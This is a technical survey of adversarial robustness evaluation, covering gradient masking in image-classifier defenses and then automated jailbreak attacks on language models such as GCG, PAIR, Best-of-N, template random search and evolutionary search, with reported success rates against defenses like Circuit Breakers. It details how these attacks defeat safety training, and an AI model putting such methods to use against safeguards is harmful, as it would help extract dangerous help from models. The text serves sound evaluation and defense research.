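The defense puts a front end, a small convolutional network designed to remove noise from pictures, before an ordinary image classifier. A skip connection adds the input image to the output of the front end's layers, so the layers only compute a correction. Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD examples. They used a learning rate of about one millionth and at most one pass through the training images, whereas robust training on CIFAR-10 typically takes dozens of passes. The trained front end returned almost the same image it received, so accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same.

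No part of this design would obviously mask gradients. Every step is differentiable, and skip connections are meant to help gradients pass through many layers. When Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients, they found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% were below 0.01. They showed that the front end masks gradients but did not explain how.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Zero-order PGD estimates slopes by raising and lowering small groups of pixels. The BPDA attack skips the front end when it computes the gradient.

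| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random ensemble of three | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 | – |
| Random ensemble of three, with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

The usual test works on a single network with a front end. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only 3 points, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks still left it at 75%, but the Square Attack reduced it to 1%. The gradient-free attacks were weaker on ImageNet. Against a vision transformer with a front end, the Square Attack left accuracy at 21% and zero-order PGD left it at 62%. The results were similar without the front end (18% and 60%), so the front end does not explain the attacks' weakness.

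The random ensemble has three networks and picks one at random for each query. Without front ends, the CIFAR-10 ensemble has no real defense and PGD reduces it to 2%, yet the Square Attack leaves 76%. Random selection defeats the gradient-free attacks and the front ends defeat PGD, so an ensemble with front ends resists both. (On ImageNet, a plain ensemble of ResNet-18 networks kept only 2% under the Square Attack, the same as a single network. Random selection helps only if the members disagree, and these members may have been nearly identical.)

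Under AutoAttack with averaged gradients, the best of these ensembles matched or beat the top entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. Their accuracy was 74% on CIFAR-10 (71.1% for the leaderboard's best), 54% on CIFAR-100 (42.7%) and 63% on ImageNet (59.6%). The samples were small, with margins of error of 5 to 9 points. Under BPDA, the ensembles' accuracy was between 0% and 5%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and Boytsov and colleagues note that the software only prints an easily missed warning.

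Light adversarial training of the classifiers made the error larger. After training at ε = 2/255, an ensemble with front ends kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues built adversarial examples on the classifiers without front ends and transferred them to the ensemble, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

AutoAttack can work on random ensembles whose gradients are usable. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles of three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without front ends. The weakest of these ensembles had 64% accuracy under plain PGD and 29% under AutoAttack. The lower figure is about the average accuracy of the members when PGD attacked each one separately.

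### Why randomness breaks the accept-if-better rule

The Square Attack keeps a change only if it brings the margin below the lowest so far, which assumes that every query measures the same function. Suppose each query goes to one of three networks at random. The current image has margins of 4, 5 and 6 on them, and the lowest margin so far is the first network's 4. A new square lowers all three margins by 0.5, to 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The attack keeps the square only if the query goes to the first network, so it discards a useful change two times out of three.

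It can also keep harmful changes. A square that lowers the first network's margin to 3.9 but raises the others to 6 and 7 has the same one-in-three chance of being accepted. The attack therefore drifts toward an image that only the first network misclassifies. It stops when that network's margin falls below zero, although the ensemble will still classify the image correctly on about two of every three later queries.

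Each PGD step follows the gradient of whichever network the ensemble picks, without comparing readings in this way. Boytsov and colleagues found that the resulting examples fooled all three networks when the networks shared a design.

Random noise in the input has a similar effect. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, the attacker who tries a change μu observes

$$h_\nu(x) = f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2)$$

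where f is the margin, and νv₁ and νv₂ are the noise that the defender adds to the two queries. The attacker accepts the change if this difference is negative, even if the noise alone made it negative.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel made the margin between class probabilities on CIFAR-10 vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the errors are roughly normal, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2 ≈ 0.057. A change that lowers the margin by 0.02 then appears to raise it about 36% of the time, while a change that lowers it by 0.2 almost never does. Averaging ten queries at each point reduces the 36% to 13% but takes ten times as many queries.

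*Random Noise Defense* also proves a bound on the probability that noise reverses the sign of the difference:

$$P \le \frac{2 L_0 \nu \sqrt{d}}{|h(x)|}$$

Here d is the number of input values, L₀ is the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and h(x) is the true difference. The bound grows with the noise and shrinks as the attacker's changes have larger effects. But it's an upper limit on how often the noise misleads an attacker, so it doesn't guarantee that the defense works.

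### Defenses aimed at the queries

Some defenses make adversarial examples harder to find through queries without removing them. This can be useful for a company whose attackers see only outputs and pay for each one. But when a gradient-free attack is used to evaluate robustness, these defenses make the model look more robust than it is.

**Input noise.** Byun and colleagues added noise to each image before an ImageNet ResNet-50 classified it, which lowered clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. With 20,000 queries per image, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 87.9% to 10.0%. The success rate of HopSkipJump, which estimates a direction from labels, fell from 99.6% to 8.4%. They did not claim that such small noise stops white-box attacks.

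An attacker can respond by repeating each query and taking the most common label. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 31.0% of images with 200,000 single queries and on 46.6% when it used the same number of queries in votes of 20. With only 10,000 queries, votes of five lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because the attack could take fewer steps. The results at 200,000 queries suggest that voting helps an attacker who can make many queries, although Byun and colleagues conclude that it has limited value. They also found that noise alone could not stop an attack that uses a surrogate's gradients to guide its queries.

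The Square Attack, which was not among their six attacks, copes with noise much better. *Random Noise Defense* tested it with noise of 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, after tuning the square size and the number of repeated queries. The attack failed on only 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 10.1% of ImageNet images. Noise protected more images when the network was already robust. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, larger noise raised the attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0%.

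The defense in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* distorts the scores an attacker sees. It divides the margin between raw scores into intervals, for example from 0 to 6 and from 6 to 12, and within each one it makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls. In the first interval the reported margin is about 6 minus the true one, so if an attack lowers the true margin from 5 to 1, the attacker sees it rise from about 1 to 5.

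The boundaries between intervals also mislead the Square Attack. When the true margin falls from 6.1 to 5.9, the reported margin drops from 11.9 to 0.1, so the attack accepts the change and appears close to success. But a true margin of 3 would be reported as 3, which is worse than 0.1, so the attack rejects further progress until a single change flips the label. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defended network kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defense, adversarial training.

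The paper acknowledges that this doesn't improve worst-case robustness. An attacker who notices the sudden drops could accept small rises and large drops instead, so the paper includes a second, smoother curve that is harder to recognize. It describes decision-based attacks, which ignore the scores, as less of a threat because they need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens. But an evaluator can usually run thousands of queries.

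**Detection of similar queries.** A query attack sends many nearly identical images. For example, successive Square Attack queries may differ in a single square. Some defenses therefore store past queries and flag a series of images that resemble each other more than ordinary users' images do. *Random Noise Defense* points out that an attacker can space the queries out over time, which forces the defender to store and search a long history. A transfer attack also avoids detection, since it can succeed with a single query. If a detector blocks the Square Attack during an evaluation, the classifier itself may still be vulnerable, so the evaluator should switch the detector off to measure the classifier's robustness.

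### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, an evaluator needs to know whether it would have found an adversarial example if one existed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a unit test for this, named after the small checks that programmers run on parts of their code. It modifies the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists near each image:

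1. Make many copies of the image with small random changes well inside the perturbation limit, and one or more copies exactly at the limit.
2. Run the copies through the defended network up to its last layer and record the output.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes. Train it to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
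4. Run the original attack on the new network with its original settings, and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

Every copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the new network, so an attack that finds none is too weak. Because the earlier layers stay the same, most features that could mask the gradients remain. The test also runs a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the attack's score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

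For example, the rounding classifier from earlier sections rounds 0.53 down to 0.5, and the limit is 0.05. The inner copies also round to 0.5, and a copy at 0.48 rounds to 0.4, so a new last layer can separate them. As before, PGD never leaves 0.53, while at least one of ten random guesses usually succeeds. PGD therefore fails the test, even though the evaluator knows nothing about how robust the original classifier is.

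Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses that others had broken with stronger attacks or that they broke themselves. To pass, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of the modified networks. The original attacks failed for 11 of the 13 defenses. One of the 11 used a detector to reject suspicious images, but its evaluation had ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut the defense's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

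The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The modified networks classify every original image correctly, so this error had no effect on them. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the modified networks, which made the test too easy. A test can also be too hard, and four of the stronger attacks scored below 95% although they broke the defenses. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust an attack's failures, but not the adversarial examples it finds.

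Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" before building the attack that cut the defense's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11.3%. The original attack found adversarial examples in only 60% of the cases where one certainly existed, so the evaluation could not support the high robustness it reported.

The test doesn't depend on how an attack works, so it can check the Square Attack as well as PGD. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended attacking deliberately broken models, and similar models without the defense. Attacking the model without the defense would have revealed the problem with the random ensembles. The Square Attack also failed on the ensemble without front ends, which PGD broke easily, so its failure on the version with front ends was no evidence of robustness.

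### When PGD was the problem

The opposite error is to conclude that a model masks its gradients when the evaluator ran the gradient attack badly. A defense by Sarkar and colleagues, one of the 13 above, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the PGD attack used to evaluate it found the planted example in only 4% of tests. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the attack took too few steps and that the code kept updating some of the network's internal statistics, which changed the network during the attack. After they fixed the code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, PGD passed every test and reduced the defense's accuracy to 1% or less. A gradient-free attack might well have beaten the first version of PGD even though the network's gradients were usable.

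The test's result also depends on the choice of gradient attack. Gomes includes a network trained on one-step examples that kept 73% accuracy under FGSM and 2% under SPSA, both at ε = 8/255. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, reduced the accuracy to 0%, so the masking was less severe than the gap between FGSM and SPSA suggests. Gomes still counts it as masking because the gradient at the original image was misleading.

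A poor loss function can produce the same pattern. In the AutoAttack tests, the Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, but it did not beat Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

To separate these cases, an evaluator can first change the gradient attack. More steps, random restarts, a margin loss and, for randomized models, averaged gradients are easy to try. If these changes close the gap, the original attack was weak. If the gap closes only when the evaluator removes or bypasses part of the defense, as with the front end, that part was masking the gradients.

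### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient-free attack clearly beats a well-tuned PGD attack | PGD's accuracy figure is too high, and masking is likely | How much lower the true robust accuracy is |
| A gradient-free attack beats PGD until PGD gets more steps or a better loss | The first PGD attack was weak | Whether the improved attack is strong enough |
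| PGD does at least as well, and both leave high accuracy | This comparison shows no masking | Both attacks may miss the same examples |
| Both attacks fail on a randomized model | Very little, unless both work on a similar undefended randomized model | Whether averaging or an adaptive attack succeeds |
| A query attack fails only when noise, altered scores or a detector is active | The defense makes searching by query harder | How robust the classifier is without that protection |
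| Examples built without one part of the defense fool the full defense, where PGD had failed | That part was hiding adversarial examples from PGD | Whether an attack on the full defense would do even more damage |
| An attack misses planted examples that are not unusually hard to find | Its failures are weak evidence of robustness | Whether the original model is robust |
| An attack finds nearly all planted examples and does far better than random guessing | It has passed a necessary check | Whether it finds the original model's adversarial examples |

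## Why a failed gradient attack says little about a language model

PGD suits image classifiers because pixels can change by small amounts and the loss measures the error the attacker wants. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change their input by small amounts. The attacker also usually wants a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its developer trained it to refuse, and no simple formula measures how harmful an answer is. A gradient attack can therefore do badly on a language model that has no special defense, so when it fails on a defended model, the defense may not be the reason.

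### What separates the prompt from a harmful answer

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and anyone with the weights can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a user can submit only tokens, and most embedding values don't correspond to any token. An attack can follow the gradient to a point between tokens and then round to the nearest tokens, but rounding can undo the progress. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make the open model Vicuna produce 100 exact strings. Two attacks that optimize over continuous values produced none of them, while an attack that swaps whole tokens produced 88.

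Continuous attacks have since improved. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports that a version of PGD adapted to text succeeded on 57% of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, compared with 35% for the token-swapping attack. On the older Llama 2 7B, however, PGD succeeded on 17% and the token-swapping attack on 32%.

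Sampling is another obstacle. The model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from the probabilities it has computed, and reads that token before writing the next. If the probabilities shift slightly, the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to another. Reasoning models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over every line of reasoning r that could precede it:

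$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

If the reasoning has 100 points with two plausible continuations each, the sum over possible lines of reasoning has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰. An attacker can compute the gradient for one fixed line of reasoning, but the altered prompt may lead the model to follow a different one.

Many deployed systems also use a detector, a separate model that reads the prompt and the answer and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. The refusal doesn't show how close the blocked answer came to passing. Even an attacker with the weights of both models would have to backpropagate through the sampled text between them. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compares attacks on models with and without a detector, and lists the standard gradient attack as inapplicable to models with one.

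The last obstacle is that gradient attacks cannot directly optimize for harm. Evaluators count successes with a judge, a person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The judge reads the answer after it has been sampled, and gradients do not pass back through sampling to the prompt. Most gradient attacks therefore optimize a proxy that they can compute directly from the prompt, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to the request.

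### How GCG chooses token swaps

The token-swapping attack of Zou and colleagues is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that it changes one at a time. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with a fixed, agreeable opening. GCG works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position in the suffix.
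2. For every token in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if that token took that position. Keep a list of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from these lists and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest true loss, and repeat.

The estimate in the second step is linear. If g is the gradient at a position, e the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of a candidate, then

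$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

This saves much computation. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows more than 2.5 million single swaps, and one backward pass yields an estimate for all of them. But the formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between one token's embedding and another's. PGD can take steps small enough to make this roughly true, but an attacker who swaps tokens can't shrink the distance between their embeddings.

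Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), and moving to (a, b) changes the loss by −2a + ½(a² + b²). The gradient at the current token is (−2, 0). For a candidate at (2, 4), the linear estimate of the change is −4, but the loss rises by 6. For a candidate at (1.5, 0), the estimate is −3 and the loss falls by 1.875. GCG ranks candidates by the linear estimate, so it places the first above the second even though only the second lowers the loss.

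*TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes this kind of error to the estimate mixing direction with distance. The first candidate lies mostly to the side of the direction that lowers the loss, but it is so far away that it still gets the better estimate. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for distance, because a linear estimate's error tends to grow with the length of the jump. In the example, a penalty of 1 per unit of distance changes the estimates to about 0.47 and −1.5, which puts the useful swap first.

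Li and colleagues also measured how well the gradient's ranking of tokens agreed with the ranking by true loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect, and the distance penalty raised it to 0.285. They compared only tokens the gradient had already shortlisted, so the low agreement doesn't show that the shortlist is no better than a random one. Other evidence suggests that the gradient carries some information. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking. But when the candidates came from a method that didn't use the gradient, the tokens with the best gradient values accounted for a disproportionately large share of the improvements. Geisler and colleagues found that GCG did worse on Llama-3-8B when they replaced its shortlists with random tokens.

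GCG can work with such a rough guide because it checks the true loss before it makes a swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this check to replace the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. GCG needs many trials, about 256,000 suffixes per request in the original setup by Li and colleagues' count. It is therefore partly a random search, like the Square Attack, but it uses the gradient to shortlist the changes to try. If GCG fails, the cause may be the shortlist, the number of trials or the loss itself.

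### When an agreeable opening isn't harmful

Zou and colleagues targeted an agreeable opening that repeats the request, expecting the model to go on complying. A complete harmful answer would be too specific a target because the model might more readily give a different one, while a suffix that changes the subject could produce a single agreeable word, making that target too vague.

A low loss means the model is likely to begin with the target opening, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harmful answer. In one attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60%, but Geisler and colleagues report that the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Li and colleagues compared GCG with AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, on Gemma-3-4B. AutoDAN's final loss was almost 12 times as high as GCG's, yet it succeeded 71.8% of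 the time, compared with 80.6% for GCG.

Geisler and colleagues replaced the proxy with the judge's score. They used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, which estimates a gradient without differentiating through the sampling or the judge. The model writes K answers, and the judge gives answer yᵢ a score Rᵢ. The attack then changes the prompt x in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)\nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

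where R̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the other answers. Answers that score above the others become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With two answers that score 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.8. If the model refuses every time and all the scores are zero, so are the weights, and the attack has nothing to follow. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues included the agreeable opening among the answers and adjusted the baseline so that harmless answers still became less likely.

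They tested the method on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judge. With the same search settings, the new goal raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The new goal mattered more than the gradient, since trying random swaps and using the goal only to select the best one beat standard GCG by a wide margin.

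### Circuit Breakers

A defense can make the proxy even less useful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defense that retrains a model on harmful and ordinary text. The training keeps the model's internal activations close to their original values on ordinary text but pushes them away on harmful text, so that the model becomes incoherent when it starts a harmful answer. The paper applied this defense to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, another open model.

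The original evaluation included a white-box attack on the embeddings. This attack isn't restricted to real tokens, so it can feed the model any list of numbers and follow the gradient as PGD does. It aimed at an agreeable opening and succeeded on 9.6% of requests to the defended Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, considered this figure suspiciously low because, in other fields, attacks without a perturbation limit should reach 100%. (Athalye and colleagues had listed a shortfall of this kind among their signs of masking.)

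Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and started the attack from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of repeated letters, which raised the success rate to 51.7%. They then sampled 20 answers to each request over the course of the attack, and the rate reached 100%. They checked 20 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and found one mislabeled, but other answers to the same request were harmful.

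The defended network's gradients were therefore usable, at least for an attacker who could choose any embedding. But the attack also reached 100% success on three models without Circuit Breakers, so it can't show whether the defense helps. Users of a closed model can't submit embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check.

The success of attacks with real tokens varied widely with the method. On the 200 HarmBench requests, Geisler and colleagues measured a success rate of 2% for standard GCG and 23% for GCG that optimized the judge's score. The rate was 50% when they gave the attack harmful answers from the undefended model as targets, but they measured this only on requests where standard GCG had already succeeded against the undefended model.

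Gradient-free attacks did better still. Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), introduced in *All you need to break LLMs*, trains one language model to write jailbreaks for another, using only the target's answers and a judge's scores. With 512 attempts at each of the 60 requests used for its training, IHO succeeded on 62% of them, while GCG succeeded on none. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached 100% on HarmBench with a reinforcement-learning attack that also trains a language model to write jailbreaks. They checked their successful attacks by hand.

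Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. But their own gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests against RPO, a defense that adds an optimized safety prompt, and their reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98%. Gradient attacks can work against some defenses, but their failure against another may have several causes.

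### The undefended model as a control

A gradient-free attack that clearly beats a well-tuned PGD attack on an image classifier suggests masking, because PGD is normally stronger. An evaluator can apply this reasoning to Circuit Breakers only if they know which attack normally works best on Llama-3-8B. The table gives success rates in percent from the IHO comparison. "Undefended" means the model has only its developer's usual safety training. PAIR uses a language model to propose and revise jailbreaks, and repeated sampling tries many randomly altered copies of the request.

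| Attack | Uses the target's gradients | Undefended Llama-3-8B | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 53 | 0 |
| PAIR, usual budget | No | 19 | 0 |
| PAIR, 512 attempts | No | 33 | 5 |
| Repeated sampling | No | 73 | 5 |
| IHO | No | 73 | 62 |

Repeated sampling doesn't use the model's answers to guide later attempts, yet it beat GCG by 20 percentage points on the undefended model. It is therefore not unusual for a gradient-free attack to beat a gradient-based one on a language model, and such a result isn't by itself a sign of gradient masking.

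The change in the gap is better evidence, because it shows that the defense weakened GCG far more than IHO. IHO led GCG by 20 points on the undefended model and by 62 points on the defended one. IHO kept about 85% of its success rate. If GCG had kept the same share, it would have succeeded on 45% of requests instead of none.

That pattern is consistent with masking but doesn't prove it. Repeated sampling uses no gradient, so masked gradients can't explain why its success rate fell from 73% to 5%. Circuit Breakers evidently stops many simple jailbreaks, and GCG's suffixes may be among them. GCG and IHO also search different sets of inputs, because GCG changes only the suffix while IHO can rephrase the request itself. They have no shared limit like ε, which ensures that PGD and the Square Attack search the same set of inputs.

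The results from Geisler and colleagues help separate these explanations. Their improved attack still used gradients to search for suffixes, but it raised the success rate on Circuit Breakers from 2% to 23%. So some suffixes do work against the defense, and standard GCG missed them partly because it optimized the wrong objective. This resembles the image classifiers on which PGD failed with cross-entropy but worked with a different loss. A more direct test for masking would compare gradient-chosen swaps with random ones on both models, using the same objective throughout. If the gradient helped on the undefended model but not on the defended one, masking would be the likely reason. Geisler and colleagues report this comparison only for the undefended model.

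IHO also had advantages in the comparison that were unrelated to gradients. Its training used about 1,500 queries per request in addition to the 512 attempts, and it optimized the score of the same judge that was used to count successes. This judge, StrongREJECT, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the table counts only answers above 0.8. On 40 requests not used in training, IHO's success rate against Circuit Breakers was 72% by this judge, compared with 25% for the untrained attacker it started from. With the HarmBench judge, the rates were 60% and 50%. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore depends on the choice of judge.

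Human labels reduced the figures further. On Circuit Breakers, the judge put the untrained attacker's success rate at 36.7%, but one of the researchers labeled the answers without knowing which attack had produced them and found 11.7%. IHO remained clearly ahead of the untrained attacker after a correction based on these labels. The 62% is probably too high, but GCG's 0% still greatly understates how vulnerable the model is.

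A gradient-free check could easily have missed this. PAIR's success rate was 0% with its usual budget of 90 attempts and only 5% with 512. An evaluator who ran GCG (0%), PAIR at its usual budget (0%) and repeated sampling (5%) could have taken the consistently low success rates as a sign of robustness.

The judge's threshold also affects whether these attacks appear to fail. When *All you need to break LLMs* counts every answer that scores above 0.5, the success rates against Circuit Breakers rise to 7% for GCG, 25% for PAIR with its usual budget, 55% for repeated sampling and 100% for IHO. The lower threshold catches more partly harmful answers, but it also counts more harmless ones as harmful. With 512 attempts per request, one such mistake is enough for the attack on that request to be counted as a success.

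## Automated jailbreaks by query and by transfer

Black-box attacks on language models can be grouped by what the attacker learns from the target, and the groups are roughly the same as those for image classifiers.

| What the attacker learns | Attacks on image classifiers | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| A number that registers small progress | Square Attack, SPSA | Random search on token probabilities; PAIR, evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and IHO, guided by a judge's score |
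| Only success or failure | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, RayS | Repeated sampling; choosing among known jailbreaks by trial |
| Nothing while building the attack | Examples from a surrogate | Prompts or attacker models from another target |

The operator of an image classifier can withhold its scores, but the operator of a language model can't withhold a judge's score, because the attacker runs the judge on the reply. Even a refusal may also reveal which part of the request triggered it, and an attacker who uses a language model to write the next prompt can use that information. But a judge scores every flat refusal zero, so at first the attacker may learn no more from the judge than from a yes-or-no answer.

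Nasr and colleagues describe most of these attacks as versions of a single loop. With the query listed as a separate step, it runs as follows:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Send them to the target.
3. Score the replies.
4. Use the scores to choose what to build on, and repeat.

The Square Attack follows the same loop, using the margin as its score. Attacks on language models differ mainly in how they propose prompts and what they change after each round.

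### Repeated sampling and PAIR

Best-of-N, which Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the last step. It makes small random changes to the wording or capitalization of the request, sends each version to the target, and stops when one works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 512 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, that falls to about 5%. Best-of-N never raises the chance per attempt, so it works well on a model that already fails occasionally and badly on one that almost never does.

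Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), is designed to raise p. An attacker language model proposes a jailbreak, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the result to write the next version. The attacker's weights stay fixed, so it retains nothing it learned about the target after the conversation ends.

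PAIR's results vary widely between targets. In *LASH*, Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026) allowed it up to 160 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. According to a judge, it succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4o-mini, but on only 1% against each of Llama 2 7B and GPT-5.4-nano. An evaluator who used only PAIR would have considered Llama 2 very robust, although another attack in the same study succeeded against it on 80% of requests.

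It is unclear how much PAIR gains from refining its prompts. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the usual version ran 30 conversations of three rounds each, while another ran 512 conversations of one round each. The second version could not refine its prompts, yet it did better on all eight targets. It also had more than five times as many attempts, so the comparison shows that more attempts help but not how much refinement does. The paper also cites earlier work in which most attacks did not make a harmful answer more likely as they went on, with GCG as one of the few exceptions.

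### Random search on token probabilities

Three of the Square Attack's four inventors also developed the jailbreak that most resembles it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) place each request in a hand-written template and add a suffix. They change a few neighboring tokens of the suffix at random, and keep the change if it raises the log-probability that the reply begins with an agreeable token. GCG has the same objective but uses the gradient to choose its changes.

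Token probabilities reveal progress long before the replies change. Suppose a change to the suffix raises the probability of an agreeable first token from 0.01% to 0.02%. The log-probability rises by 0.69, which an attacker can measure with one query for each version of the suffix. An attacker who saw only the replies would need roughly 120,000 samples of each version before the difference in the number of agreeable replies reached twice its standard error.

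Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a method they call self-transfer, in which a suffix that worked on an easier request becomes the starting point for the search on a harder one. The table gives success rates in percent on 50 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
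| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| R2D2 | 8 | – | 12 |

On Llama 2, a better starting point raised the attack's success rate from 50% to 100%. An evaluator who stopped at 50% would have mistakenly attributed the remaining failures to the model's robustness, as evaluators of image defenses did when they ran PGD from too few starting points.

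R2D2 is the most instructive case because its developers had trained it against GCG. In an earlier evaluation, with different requests and a different judge, GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests. If masked gradients were the reason for this low rate, a gradient-free search over suffixes should have done much better, but it reached only 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then used a template with a different structure, which succeeded on 90% of requests without any search and on 100% with random search. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests of the form that GCG produces but remained vulnerable to others. Its low score under GCG therefore made it look more robust than it was, although these results give no evidence of gradient masking.

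Attacks on GPT-4o also depended on the template. The standard template succeeded on none of the requests, and adding random search helped little. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests alone and on 100% with random search and self-transfer. So a gradient-free search can fail because it starts from a poor prompt, and in this case a person fixed that by rewriting the prompt.

Noise also complicates random search on a commercial service. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times. Even with the temperature set to zero and a fixed random seed, the log-probability of the most likely first token ranged from about −0.66 to −0.54, which is a probability of 52% to 58%. As with randomized image classifiers, the attacker may therefore reject a useful change or keep a useless one. The noise made the search less effective but didn't prevent it from working.

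Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran a test much like the one Zimmermann and colleagues ran on image classifiers with planted adversarial examples. Contestants in a 2024 competition received five versions of Llama 2 7B, each trained to answer harmful requests when the prompt ended with a secret string, and searched for the strings. A separate model scored the safety of the replies, and lower scores were better for the attacker. The total over the five models was 12.66 without any string, −30.22 with the strings that random search found, and −37.48 with the true strings. The random search entry won first place, but Andriushchenko and colleagues had first compared the five models' weights to cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 480 candidates. They considered plain random search over the whole vocabulary particularly inefficient, so the result supports random search only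 with a good shortlist.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary attacks keep a pool of candidates instead of a single best one. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model reads some past attempts, with their scores and the target's replies, and writes new variants. The attack stores the best candidates in separate groups by length and diversity, so that one early success doesn't displace other approaches.

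The score was the hardest part to design. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score can't distinguish promising failures from other failures, so the search becomes random. They did not find log-probabilities useful either. Instead, they had another language model score attempts from 1 to 10, and they gave these scores and the target's full replies to the model that writes the variants. The judge's score takes the place of the margin, and the replies provide extra guidance.

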